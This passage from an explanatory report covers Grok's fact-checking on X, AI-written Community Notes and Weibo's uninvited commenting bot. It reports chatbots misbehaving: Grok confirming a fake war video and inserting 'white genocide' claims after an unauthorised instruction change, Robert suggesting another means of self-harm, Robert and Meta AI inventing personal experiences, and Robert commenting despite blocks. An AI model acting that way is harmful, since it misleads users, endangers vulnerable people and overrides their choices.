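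The study also counted only attacks on the person who made the correction. Some users direct their anger at Grok instead, as the adversary and stooge roles show. That could still benefit Tomas, who would be spared the insults, but it wouldn't make the thread any friendlier. The study is therefore weak evidence that Grok protects people who correct misinformation. As Caramancion acknowledges, it also can't establish that they called Grok for protection, because some may just have found it convenient. A better test would randomly assign people to write a correction themselves, ask a neutral question or tag Grok, and then count the attacks on all of them, including those who received no replies.

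### Whether callers believe the answers

People call on Grok millions of times a week, which shows that they rely on it as a convenient source, and the truth arbiter role shows that some treat it as a referee. Users who quote an earlier Grok post to support a point also expect other people to accept its word. But we can't tell from a call whether the caller believed the answer. Someone who asks "@grok is this true?" may want to know, may be testing Grok, or may only want to embarrass the person who made the claim. In the Reddit posts about legal problems, users described what they had done with a chatbot's advice, but threads on X usually end without anyone saying what they did with Grok's answer.

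It is even harder to tell from the threads whether users changed their minds. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Bobek and colleagues asked users for their opinions before and after they read a reply. A user who thanks Grok for agreeing with him hasn't necessarily changed his opinion, and one who stops arguing may be convinced or may have lost interest.

*@GrokSet* shows that in most threads involving Grok, two people who have each exchanged posts with the same third person rarely exchange posts with each other, so these threads aren't really group discussions. The exceptions are some small groups, usually of fewer than 20 participants. Many long threads on X may look like this without a chatbot, but the study had no such threads for comparison. The lower number of replies to Grok's posts doesn't show whether Grok ended a pointless dispute or a useful discussion.

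The 38% of tagging posts that Grok doesn't answer might provide the missing comparison. If some go unanswered more or less at random, researchers could compare what people write after Grok replies with what they write when it doesn't. They would first have to rule out that the unanswered posts come from different users or concern different subjects. Usage limits make such differences quite likely.

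## Fact-checking on X: Grok's answers and AI-written Community Notes

Someone who doubts a post on X can tag Grok and often gets an answer within minutes. Contributors can also write a Community Note, a correction that X shows under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with one another, though it has made serious mistakes about breaking news. Community Notes are much more prominent than Grok's replies, but most never appear, and AI now writes about half of those that do.

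### Who asks, and about whose posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all the English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's bot on X, between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues and Mei and colleagues reported much higher shares for Grok, from 18% to 22%, probably because Renault and colleagues defined a fact-checking request more narrowly.

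People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary raters had found the same difference in earlier research, so the bots' ratings don't necessarily reflect a shared bias. Republicans who asked about posts from their own side may not have distrusted them, because some people call on Grok hoping it will back a post they agree with.

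Many of the posts that people question on X turn out to be true, so a good fact-checker there has to confirm claims as well as correct them. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Among the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. This share relies on Grok's own verdicts, but a Perplexity model that judged a sample of the same posts agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

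### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

When both bots rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining 33.8% were milder disagreements, such as one rating of "false" and one of undecided.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than Grok (54.5%) or Perplexity (57.7%) agreed with a fact-checker.

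The 45.5% figure isn't Grok's error rate, because the professional fact-checkers also disagreed with each other 36% of the time. Suppose a post says that shop sales rose by 10% after a street closure, which is correct for the first year but not for the second. One fact-checker might rate the post true and another misleading, so Grok would disagree with at least one of them whatever it answered.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. If the 100 posts were a random selection of the posts users asked about, Grok's agreement rate could plausibly be from 45% to 64%. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers is more certain than that range suggests because everyone judged the same posts. But the 3-point gap between Grok and Perplexity is far too small to show which is better. Estimates for particular subjects are even less certain. If 15 of the posts were about wars, the estimate for those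 would be uncertain by about 25 points in either direction.

A revised version of the study, from September 2026, covers more posts. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 requests and compares verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. This gap of 1.4 points is smaller than in the earlier version. More than half of the change came from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, which fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4 points.

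Matching individual fact-checkers is also a lower standard than matching a panel of them. If at least two of the three fact-checkers agreed on every post, the 59.3% figure implies that all three agreed on about 39% of the posts and only two agreed on the other 61%, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 1/3 = 0.593. A bot that always sided with the majority would then have agreed with an individual fact-checker about 80% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3). Grok-3's 57.9% is therefore close to what another professional would score, but far below the 80% that would come from always matching the panel's majority.

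In the earlier version, the Grok models that developers can use directly did better than the public bot, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The public bot may do worse because it has to reply briefly and quickly. The researchers may also have queried the developer models later, when more corrections were online. In that case, the difference would be partly due to timing, and would not help someone who asks Grok during the first hour of a rumour.

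Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had identified as misleading. Some of these posts could have made a correct central claim in a misleading context. Wack and Warren also found that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, so readers often have to trust the answer or search for evidence themselves.

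### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Participants read fact-checks by the LLMs, and the researchers measured whether their beliefs about the claims became more accurate. Some learned which model had written the fact-check.

The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies, though the study's abstract doesn't give the effect in points. As a rough guide, Glauser describes an experiment with over 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Grok's effect may be a different size because its fact-checks are written answers rather than labels.

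Democratic and Republican participants responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. Republicans, who also use Grok more, were probably more receptive to it, though this isn't in the abstract. Grok's name appears on all its replies on X, so the results from participants who knew the source are more realistic.

The split is probably about Grok rather than AI in general. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when they knew that AI was involved. This agrees with Gallegos and colleagues' finding that an AI label hardly changes how persuasive a message is. Grok, however, belongs to Elon Musk, and many Americans have strong political opinions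 about him.

A wrong fact-check can also do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested an early LLM that correctly identified most false headlines. People who saw its verdicts were still no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the LLM wrongly labeled them false, and they believed dubious headlines more when its verdict was unsure. About half of the posts that people ask Grok about may be true, so wrongly rejecting true claims could be as common a problem as accepting false ones.

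Nobody has measured these effects in actual threads, where a typical reply reaches few people besides the person who asked. The survey also guaranteed that participants read a fact-check.

### How Grok's errors arise and spread

In June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport received over 6.8 million views on X. The person who posted it claimed it was real and invited users to check with Grok. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, found in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* that users tagged Grok 353 times under the video and that it replied 312 times. Its answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute.

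In some replies, Grok correctly described the video as probably fake. In others, it said the video showed damage to Tel Aviv's airport and cited a real missile attack from the previous month. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some replies misreported the text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Of the replies posted before a Community Note appeared, 31% confirmed damage to the Tel Aviv airport.

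Such contradictions can arise because an LLM chooses its words partly at random, and because different users' questions can lead Grok's search to different material. Accurate news can also mislead it. When asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News and CNN reports about Iranian strikes as evidence that the footage was authentic, although the reports showed only that there had been strikes.

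Inconsistent answers make it easy for people to find support for a false claim. Suppose each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the damage. If five people asked, the chance of at least one confirmation would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Anyone who wanted to spread the video could then share a screenshot of that reply and leave out the others.

A Community Note improved Grok's answers. The earliest screenshot of a note under the airport video is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note one minute later. It cited the note 67 times when saying that the video was not authentic, although it still called the footage real in some replies. Grok was consistent when it had no reason to take a position on whether a claim was true. In more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it always said that it couldn't verify the claim.

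In May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's earnings. DFRLab lists these unrequested claims among Grok's earlier errors. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then published the instructions so outsiders could inspect them.

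All of Grok's replies depend on the same instructions, so one change can affect thousands of threads at once. Asking Grok again would have revealed its uncertainty about the airport video, but it doesn't protect against this kind of error because the new reply depends on the same instructions. People noticed the South Africa claims quickly because they appeared in conversations about baseball. An instruction that affected only replies about South Africa would have been much harder to detect.

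Grok still made mistakes about breaking news in 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes errors during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran at the end of February. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated images during the war, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as the Iranian site Factnameh.

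AI can check claims very well when it has enough time and evidence. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an AI agent that worked overnight on 82 photos from X and produced checks that Caulfield considers beyond what one person in a thousand could do. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR, in which popular chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and did better than search engines. But Grok's replies in early 2026 took a median of 59 seconds, too little time for an investigation like the one Caulfield describes, and in the first minutes of a news event there may be no reliable evidence yet.

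### How Community Notes selects notes

Contributors write notes and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political side decide, so X's software looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. It predicts each rating *r* with a formula:

*r* = *μ* + *g* + *h* + *x* · *s*

Here *μ* is the average rating of all notes, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, and *h* is how helpful the note is to raters in general. The last term accounts for political agreement, where *x* is the rater's position on a scale inferred from past ratings and *s* is the note's slant on the same scale. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note qualifies for display if its *h* is high enough.

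Suppose all raters are equally generous and have a position of either −1 or +1. Fifty raters from each side judge note A, and 45 from the first side and 40 from the second find it helpful. All 90 raters from the first side find note B helpful, but only 3 of the 10 from the second side do. Note B has more support overall, at 93% against 85%, but the formula attributes much of that support to the note's slant. The part that both sides share, *μ* + *h*, is the average of the two sides' approval rates. This is 0.85 for note A and (1.0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65 for note B, so note A scores higher. The real software is more elaborate, but it favours notes with support from both sides for the same reason.

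Most notes never get a verdict, some because they have too few ratings and others because they have many ratings but mostly from one side. X also doesn't display notes that call a post accurate, whatever their ratings. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. By contrast, users who ask Grok about a claim can get a reply confirming it.

Of the 29,294 posts in that sample, 15.6% had received a note of any kind by October 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed one. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note. Notes are also slower than Grok, and the median displayed note appeared seven hours after the first request to Grok.

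A displayed note can still have a large effect, because everyone who sees the post can see it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found that a note reduces reposts by 46% or the spread of a misleading post by 62%. There is no comparable evidence that Grok's replies reduce the spread of false posts.

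### AI note writers

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer, a program that drafts and submits Community Notes without a person writing each one. Human contributors still rate the notes, and the rating form shows which ones come from AI. The programs choose from lists of posts for which users have requested a note or asked something like "@grok is this true?", so a question to Grok can now help start a Community Note.

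Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, write that X decides whether to admit a new AI writer by checking its 50 most recent test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. Once admitted, the writer has a daily limit that depends on its hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus its rejected notes, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A writer with 25 displayed and 5 rejected out of 100 such notes has a hit rate of 20% and can submit 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50.

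The most detailed outside evaluation is R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government, uses the results to argue against European-style content moderation rules and state-level AI regulation. The data come from X's public records, so other researchers can check the figures.

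| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The number of ratings per displayed note matters because volunteers' time is limited. For AI notes, it is the roughly 1.72 million ratings on all of them divided by the 5,673 that were displayed. By this measure, raters' time was about three times as productive on AI notes as on human-written ones. There was no clear difference in how long notes waited for a verdict, but that wait is counted from submission, so it leaves out the time before anyone has written a note.

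The comparison is somewhat unfair to human writers. All the AI notes called a post misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes called a post accurate, so X could not display them. Without those notes, the human display rate rises from 8.9% to about 10.9%, still well below the AI rate of 18.0%. The 908 ratings per displayed human note include ratings of notes that had no chance of appearing. X's quotas also favour AI writers that raters like, so some of the AI's advantage comes from how X selects its writers.

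*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a single AI writer and found the opposite result for display rates. X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The AI's notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. Raters rejected 1.1% of them, compared with 4.1% of the human notes, and average helpfulness scores were about the same. The human display rate was twice as high as in R Street's data, so the two studies evidently compared AI with quite different sets of human notes.

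Both studies measured success by whether raters approved of a note, not by whether an expert found it accurate. The raters' main complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, against 42.4% for human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Such notes may be accurate without improving the discussion.

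R Street also estimates that the AI notes replaced professional fact-checking work worth between $577,000 and $3.4 million. The lower figure is what all 31,464 notes would cost at 20 minutes each and $55.11 an hour. But 82% of those notes never appeared. Counting only the displayed notes, the same assumptions give a range of about $104,000 to $625,000.

X itself has since become the main AI writer. Miller and colleagues report that its program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026. R Street had attributed most of the productive AI writers to small operators, often individuals, but also said it couldn't determine who ran the accounts. The researcher Renée DiResta reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that now dominate the system. Human raters can still reject their notes, but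 one company's models increasingly determine which posts get proposed corrections and what those corrections contain.

### Stalled notes in the Los Angeles election

More and better notes don't help if raters can't agree on them. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a new batch of 24,000 votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. The Associated Press's vote feed had updated the candidates in two groups, one minute apart, and someone had taken a screenshot between the updates. Across both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

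In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Those posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, many with links to the county's official results. AI writers produced 13 of the 60 notes without human help. X displayed none of the 60. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters didn't reach the agreement across political lines that X's formula requires.

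Most notes on political subjects fail. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of the AI's political notes and 5.7% of the human ones, so a few unsuccessful notes would not be surprising. But all 51 failed, even though official records clearly refuted the claim and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had called it false. DiResta concludes that when one side strongly wants to believe a claim, its raters can effectively veto a correction. Notes may also fail because the people who rate them are often those who saw the post, and they may come mostly from one side.

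AI also made mistakes in this case. X has a separate tool that drafts a "collaborative note" when an experienced contributor flags a post, then revises it after feedback from raters. Its first draft wrongly stated that the batch contained no votes for Pratt, because news sites had briefly shown what was in the screenshot. The tool later corrected the error. Grok initially described the result as anomalous but noted that the data might be incomplete, and disputed the rumour only after corrections were online. Some contributors wrote Community Notes citing Grok's early answers as confirmation of the claim.

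The problem extended beyond Los Angeles. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, examined false claims on X about the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of them had no displayed note.

### Whether Grok displaced human notes

Grok could have made this shortage worse if contributors stopped writing notes because Grok had already answered the question. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch in March 2025 to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the following three months, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a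 substantial fall in new notes and suggest that Grok may be a substitute for them, but don't claim to have shown that it caused the fall.

The timing is consistent with an effect of Grok, but projecting from only the three months before the launch is risky. Those months included the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, when political arguments on X may have been unusually frequent. If they were, a return to normal afterwards would look like an effect of Grok. Repeating the analysis at earlier dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit, would show how often Community Notes fell below its projected level without a new chatbot.

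Bobek and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Of 69,157 posts under which users had called Grok in spring 2025, only 4.9% had received a Community Note. After adjusting for popularity and other differences, the researchers found that posts with more calls to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a displayed note. They conclude that the two systems mostly operate in parallel and complement each other.

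However, a small overlap doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose Ines used to write notes on dubious posts about traffic but now only asks Grok about them. Those posts will have an answer from Grok and no note, so displacement would keep the overlap small. The comparison by number of calls doesn't settle the question either, because every post in the sample had at least one call. To find out whether Grok reduces notes, researchers would need a comparison group of similar posts or contributors without access to Grok.

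Grok and Community Notes have also become more connected since then. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 15.6% of the posts had a note, compared with 10% of the posts that people asked Grok to verify in spring 2025. Part of this increase may be because Wack and Warren left out replies, which rarely get notes. But AI note writers now also look for posts that people have asked Grok about.

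Miller and colleagues argue that AI writers add to human work instead of replacing it. Human contributors wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during R Street's study, with no clear decline as AI output grew. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before it admitted AI writers. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that no person felt the need to write another. But some people might have written a note if an AI hadn't already written one. The Community Writer submits its note first on 60% of the posts for which others also write notes.

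X's own figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of displayed notes in September, everyone else produced 1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89 times as many as human contributors had a year earlier, a fall of about 11%. The human decline must be larger, because "everyone else" includes outside AI writers. The cause could be competition from AI notes, a continuing effect of Grok, or volunteers losing interest for other reasons. AI notes have still more than made up for the loss, so readers see more corrections than a year earlier.

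AI note writers can't make up for a loss of raters as they can for a loss of writers, because people still decide which notes X shows. More than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for display. If Grok did draw people away from Community Notes, the fall in ratings that Zhou and Hou found may therefore matter more than the fall in writing.

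## Weibo's Comment Robert: a chatbot that replies uninvited

Grok usually joins a thread because somebody has tagged it. Comment Robert, a chatbot account run by the Chinese platform Weibo, also comments on posts without being asked. Users have found its comments funny, comforting and cruel. Posts tend to attract more comments from people after Robert has replied, but the evidence comes mostly from users who wanted a reply.

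### How Robert finds its posts

The name plays on how similar "Robert" and "robot" sound, and some English sources call the account Comment Robot. According to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024), users first noticed it in early December 2023, when a verified account they had no connection with started commenting on their posts. Some were puzzled until local media revealed that it was a chatbot. TMTPost's *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了* (roughly, "Humanity declares war on AI to find a living person in the comments"), a critical opinion piece from November 2026, dates the official start to July 2023, so Weibo may have run the account for months before it attracted attention.

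Robert can comment within seconds on any public post of more than ten characters, according to TMTPost. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of posts as random. Users can also tag Robert, as they do with Grok, and since March 2024 it has been able to continue a conversation instead of leaving a single comment. Readers can recognise it by its well-known account name. It had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025.

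Users have had difficulty avoiding Robert. In January 2024, Weibo apologised for offending users and said that Robert would interact only with people who followed it. But Global Voices reported complaints that Robert still commented on the posts of people who had blocked it, without notifying them, so other readers could see the comment before the author knew about it. According to TMTPost, any ordinary user's post could trigger a comment in 2026, although a setting deep in the menus now lets users opt out of interactions with Robert.

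Weibo said it wanted to improve ordinary users' experience and get them to post more. Xu Dongni, who manages the platform's interaction features, told the newspaper Southern Weekly that many people use Weibo as a "tree hole", a place to confide things, but get no likes or comments. The company also has a commercial reason to keep its comment sections busy. Advertising and marketing bring in about 84% of its revenue, and its monthly users fell from 605 million in September 2023 to 561 million in June 2026.

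### The Robert Victims Alliance

People who had received odd replies began sending them to a Weibo account called the Robert Victims Alliance, whose community grew to more than 390,000 members. Chen and colleagues collected over 4,100 of these submissions, from 31 January to 31 December 2024. Most were screenshots, so the researchers extracted the text with text recognition and separated the original post, Robert's reply and anything the user had added about it. They kept 3,946 submissions.

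Three researchers read 820 of the submissions and sorted them into six subjects. They trained a program on these labels and on extra examples written by GPT-4, then used it to classify the rest. The program matched 93% of the hand-assigned labels, but it had been trained on those same labels, so it may have been less accurate on the other submissions.

Most submissions were about relationships, daily life and identity, or study and work. The rest were about social events, fan culture and entertainment, or sexuality and other sensitive subjects. Robert also appeared in public debates, such as one about whether high-speed trains should sell sanitary pads. Submissions about social issues, sexuality and other sensitive subjects attracted the most likes, reposts and comments.

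Many replies matched the wording of a post but missed its meaning. Chen and colleagues describe a user who hoped to win concert tickets in a lottery. Robert wished that every city on the user's musical map would be sold out, which would not help someone who still needed a ticket. When another user wrote that a team leader was in heaven, Robert replied that its own family and colleagues were there too. A third user wished their loved ones health and happiness in the new year, and Robert wished them the same but added that it was unlikely.

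Users' reactions were just as mixed. Some thanked Robert or called it "little radish head", while others were angry or disappointed because it seemed sarcastic or ignored their feelings. Chen and colleagues used Baidu software to score the emotional tone of each text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Many users whose original post was sad or frustrated sounded more positive after Robert replied, but some who had posted something cheerful became angry.

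That improvement is weak evidence that Robert comforted anyone. A user who complains about an awful day and then shares Robert's silly reply with thousands of strangers will probably write a more cheerful caption, even if the reply didn't improve their mood. Very negative posts also leave more room for the user's next text to score as more positive. The study didn't include similar posts that Robert left unanswered, so it can't separate these explanations from a real benefit.

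The automated toxicity scores were also misleading. Perspective, a Google service, gave Robert's replies low average scores for toxicity and insults, but when the researchers read replies that had upset people, they found harm that the scores did not reflect. In the most serious example, a user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades or tattoo needles, and an early version of Robert suggested another way to self-harm. The reply was cheerful and contained no insult, so a reader needs the original post to see what is wrong with it.

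### Why the screenshots can't show how often Robert offends

Users share the replies that amuse or offend them, and an account named after victims is especially likely to attract complaints. The screenshots therefore show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

The distortion could be very large. Robert might, for example, write 95,000 bland comments, 4,000 funny ones and 1,000 hurtful ones. If users sent the account screenshots of one in 1,000 of the bland comments, one in 50 of the funny ones and one in 10 of the hurtful ones, it would receive 95, 80 and 100 screenshots respectively. Hurtful comments would then make up 36% of the collection but only 1% of what Robert wrote. Nobody knows the real sharing rates, so researchers can't use the screenshots to work out what proportion of Robert's comments are hurtful.

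Changes over time are uncertain for the same reason. Submissions about personal feelings became less common during 2024, while those about fan culture held steady or grew. People may have stopped confiding in Robert, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or they may have tired of sharing its replies about feelings.

A much larger collection has nearly the opposite bias. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent*, gathered 557,645 interactions from 304,400 people over 17 months, all from posts in which users had tagged Robert. The dataset shows that many people want to talk to Robert, but they averaged fewer than two interactions each. People who ignored an uninvited comment may well be the largest group, and neither collection records them well.

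*When AI Joins the Thread* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2027) found that the style of Robert's replies varies systematically with the user's gender. This doesn't by itself show that Robert would answer the same post differently if it came from a man or a woman, because men and women may write different kinds of posts.

### Whether more people join in

Robert doesn't answer everyone who tags it, so researchers could make a comparison that the Grok studies lacked. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) compared posts from January 2024 that tagged Robert and received a comment from it with posts that tagged it and received none. About 40% of the posts that tagged Robert that month got a comment. Those posts received 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Users' earlier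 posts had averaged roughly three to four comments, so the increase amounts to about one extra comment at most. Lysyakov says that the people who joined in were often responding to each other and not to Robert.

Robert was more likely to answer some kinds of tags than others. For example, it was about 36 percentage points more likely to answer someone who simply asked for a comment than someone who asked for its opinion on a subject. The researchers adjusted for the content of the post and the kind of user, and comments still increased when they counted only posts where Robert had commented first.

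They also used the element of chance in who gets a reply. When many people tag Robert in the same minute, each is less likely to get an answer, for reasons that have little to do with their post. Using this method, they also found a positive effect, but the estimates implied that one comment from Robert multiplied the number of other comments more than tenfold. A more flexible version still implied more than a threefold increase. Effects that large are hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

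All these users had asked for a comment. The study's closest evidence on uninvited replies comes from a separate set of 34,097 posts that named Robert without tagging it. The posts Robert commented on, fewer than 4% of the set, got roughly 50% more comments than the others. However, about 70% of the posts in a small sample were discussing Robert itself, so their readers may have enjoyed seeing it reply. Uninvited replies to posts on other subjects, such as a death in the family, could have a very different effect.

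The team also ran an online experiment with 348 active Weibo users, who saw posts with a comment from Robert, a comment from a person or no comment, and rated how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. According to Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025), both kinds of comment increased engagement, with no significant difference between them. Each group had only a little over 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Many participants praised Robert's comments as relevant and helpful, which many of the comments collected by the Victims Alliance were not. The experiment therefore shows how good chatbot comments can affect people's intentions to engage, but it didn't measure their behaviour.

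Gao and colleagues found that Robert's comments did not increase users' overall posting, the result Weibo wanted most, although users who received a comment later wrote more posts involving Robert. Robert also tended to comment more on less active users' posts, even though active users' posts gained more from its comments. Gao recommends that Weibo direct more comments to active users. This might raise total engagement, but it would take replies away from the people with empty comment sections whom Xu says Robert is meant to help.

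Weibo has also let chatbots reply to fans from influencers' accounts, with an "AI Agent" tag beside the name. The influencers don't write or approve these replies. Levitt (2026), in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*, reports that these replies can also increase interaction. Fans who comment on an influencer's post presumably want some response, so a chatbot's reply is probably more welcome there than on a stranger's post.

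None of these studies rated the quality of what people wrote after Robert had commented, and more comments don't necessarily make a better discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written summaries in simulated social media feeds. Users' comments improved in quality without becoming systematically more toxic, but engagement fell, so a platform that only counted comments would have missed the improvement.

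### When nobody asked a question

People who tag Grok choose to get a machine's answer, but Robert can comment on posts by people who didn't ask for a reply. This matters for "tree hole" posts, in which people confide in an empty comment section. Some of them hope that someone will answer, while others may want to write something down without having to deal with a reply. Robert can't reliably tell them apart, and a clumsy answer to a private worry can hurt even when everyone knows that a chatbot wrote it.

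In April 2024, the Associated Press reported a similar case on Facebook. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had joined a conversation in a private group for mothers in Manhattan and claimed to have a child at school in New York City. When members challenged it, it apologised and said that it was a language model and had no children. The comments later disappeared. Like Robert's claim about its family in heaven, this was an invented experience from an openly labelled chatbot. Unlike the users of r/changemyview, readers could tell that it was false, but it was still useless as advice from another parent.

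According to Facebook's help page at the time, Meta AI would reply in a group if someone tagged it or if a question had gone unanswered for an hour, and administrators could turn it off. Robert's trigger is much looser because a post doesn't have to contain a question and the comment can arrive within seconds. Waiting an hour gives people a chance to answer first. A few seconds is too soon to know whether anyone else will reply, so Robert also comments on posts that people would soon have replied to anyway.

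Once Robert has commented, a post's author can no longer tell from the comment count whether another person responded. The Weibo data can't establish whether a chatbot's reply is better for the author's wellbeing than no reply, and even if it is, people may care who the reply came from.

There is no good evidence on whether Robert's comments change opinions. Chen and colleagues studied tone and subject matter, while Gao and colleagues studied likes, comments and posting. Neither team asked the people who posted, or bystanders, for their views on an issue before and after reading a comment. An effect is possible because Robert appears under posts about public controversies. But its short jokes and words of comfort contain few of the checkable claims that made chatbots persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

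More chatbots now post in Weibo's comments. On 30 October 2026, the comedian Pang Bo announced that he had finally found the setting to keep one of Robert's sister accounts away, and that his Weibo page would preserve the last spark of human civilisation. TMTPost reports that the official account of Qwen, another chatbot, replied two minutes later. The reply congratulated him on the peace and quiet, called his page "our" refuge and became the top comment.

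On the video site Bilibili and the forum Baidu Tieba, users now run their own commenting bots, many of them with the same blue whale-girl picture. A programmer known as Yupi complained that these bots had filled the comments under one of his tutorials, tagging and complimenting each other, and made it hard for him to find what human viewers had written. One chatbot comment may encourage people to join in, as it did on Weibo in January 2024, but that result is weak evidence of what happens when a comment section has hundreds of them.

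## Discussion groups with AI tools and AI participants

On Weibo, more people joined in after a chatbot had commented, but nobody rated the quality of their comments. Other researchers have studied quality more directly by setting up small online discussions, some with AI and some without. The AI made comments longer, brought in more arguments and left fewer people without a reply. Participants often thought the discussion was no better, and sometimes thought it was worse.

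### Tools that help people write

The first large experiment took place in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, had 1,574 Americans discuss gun laws online, each paired with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one person three rewordings of a message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. Writers could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their original message, and they accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

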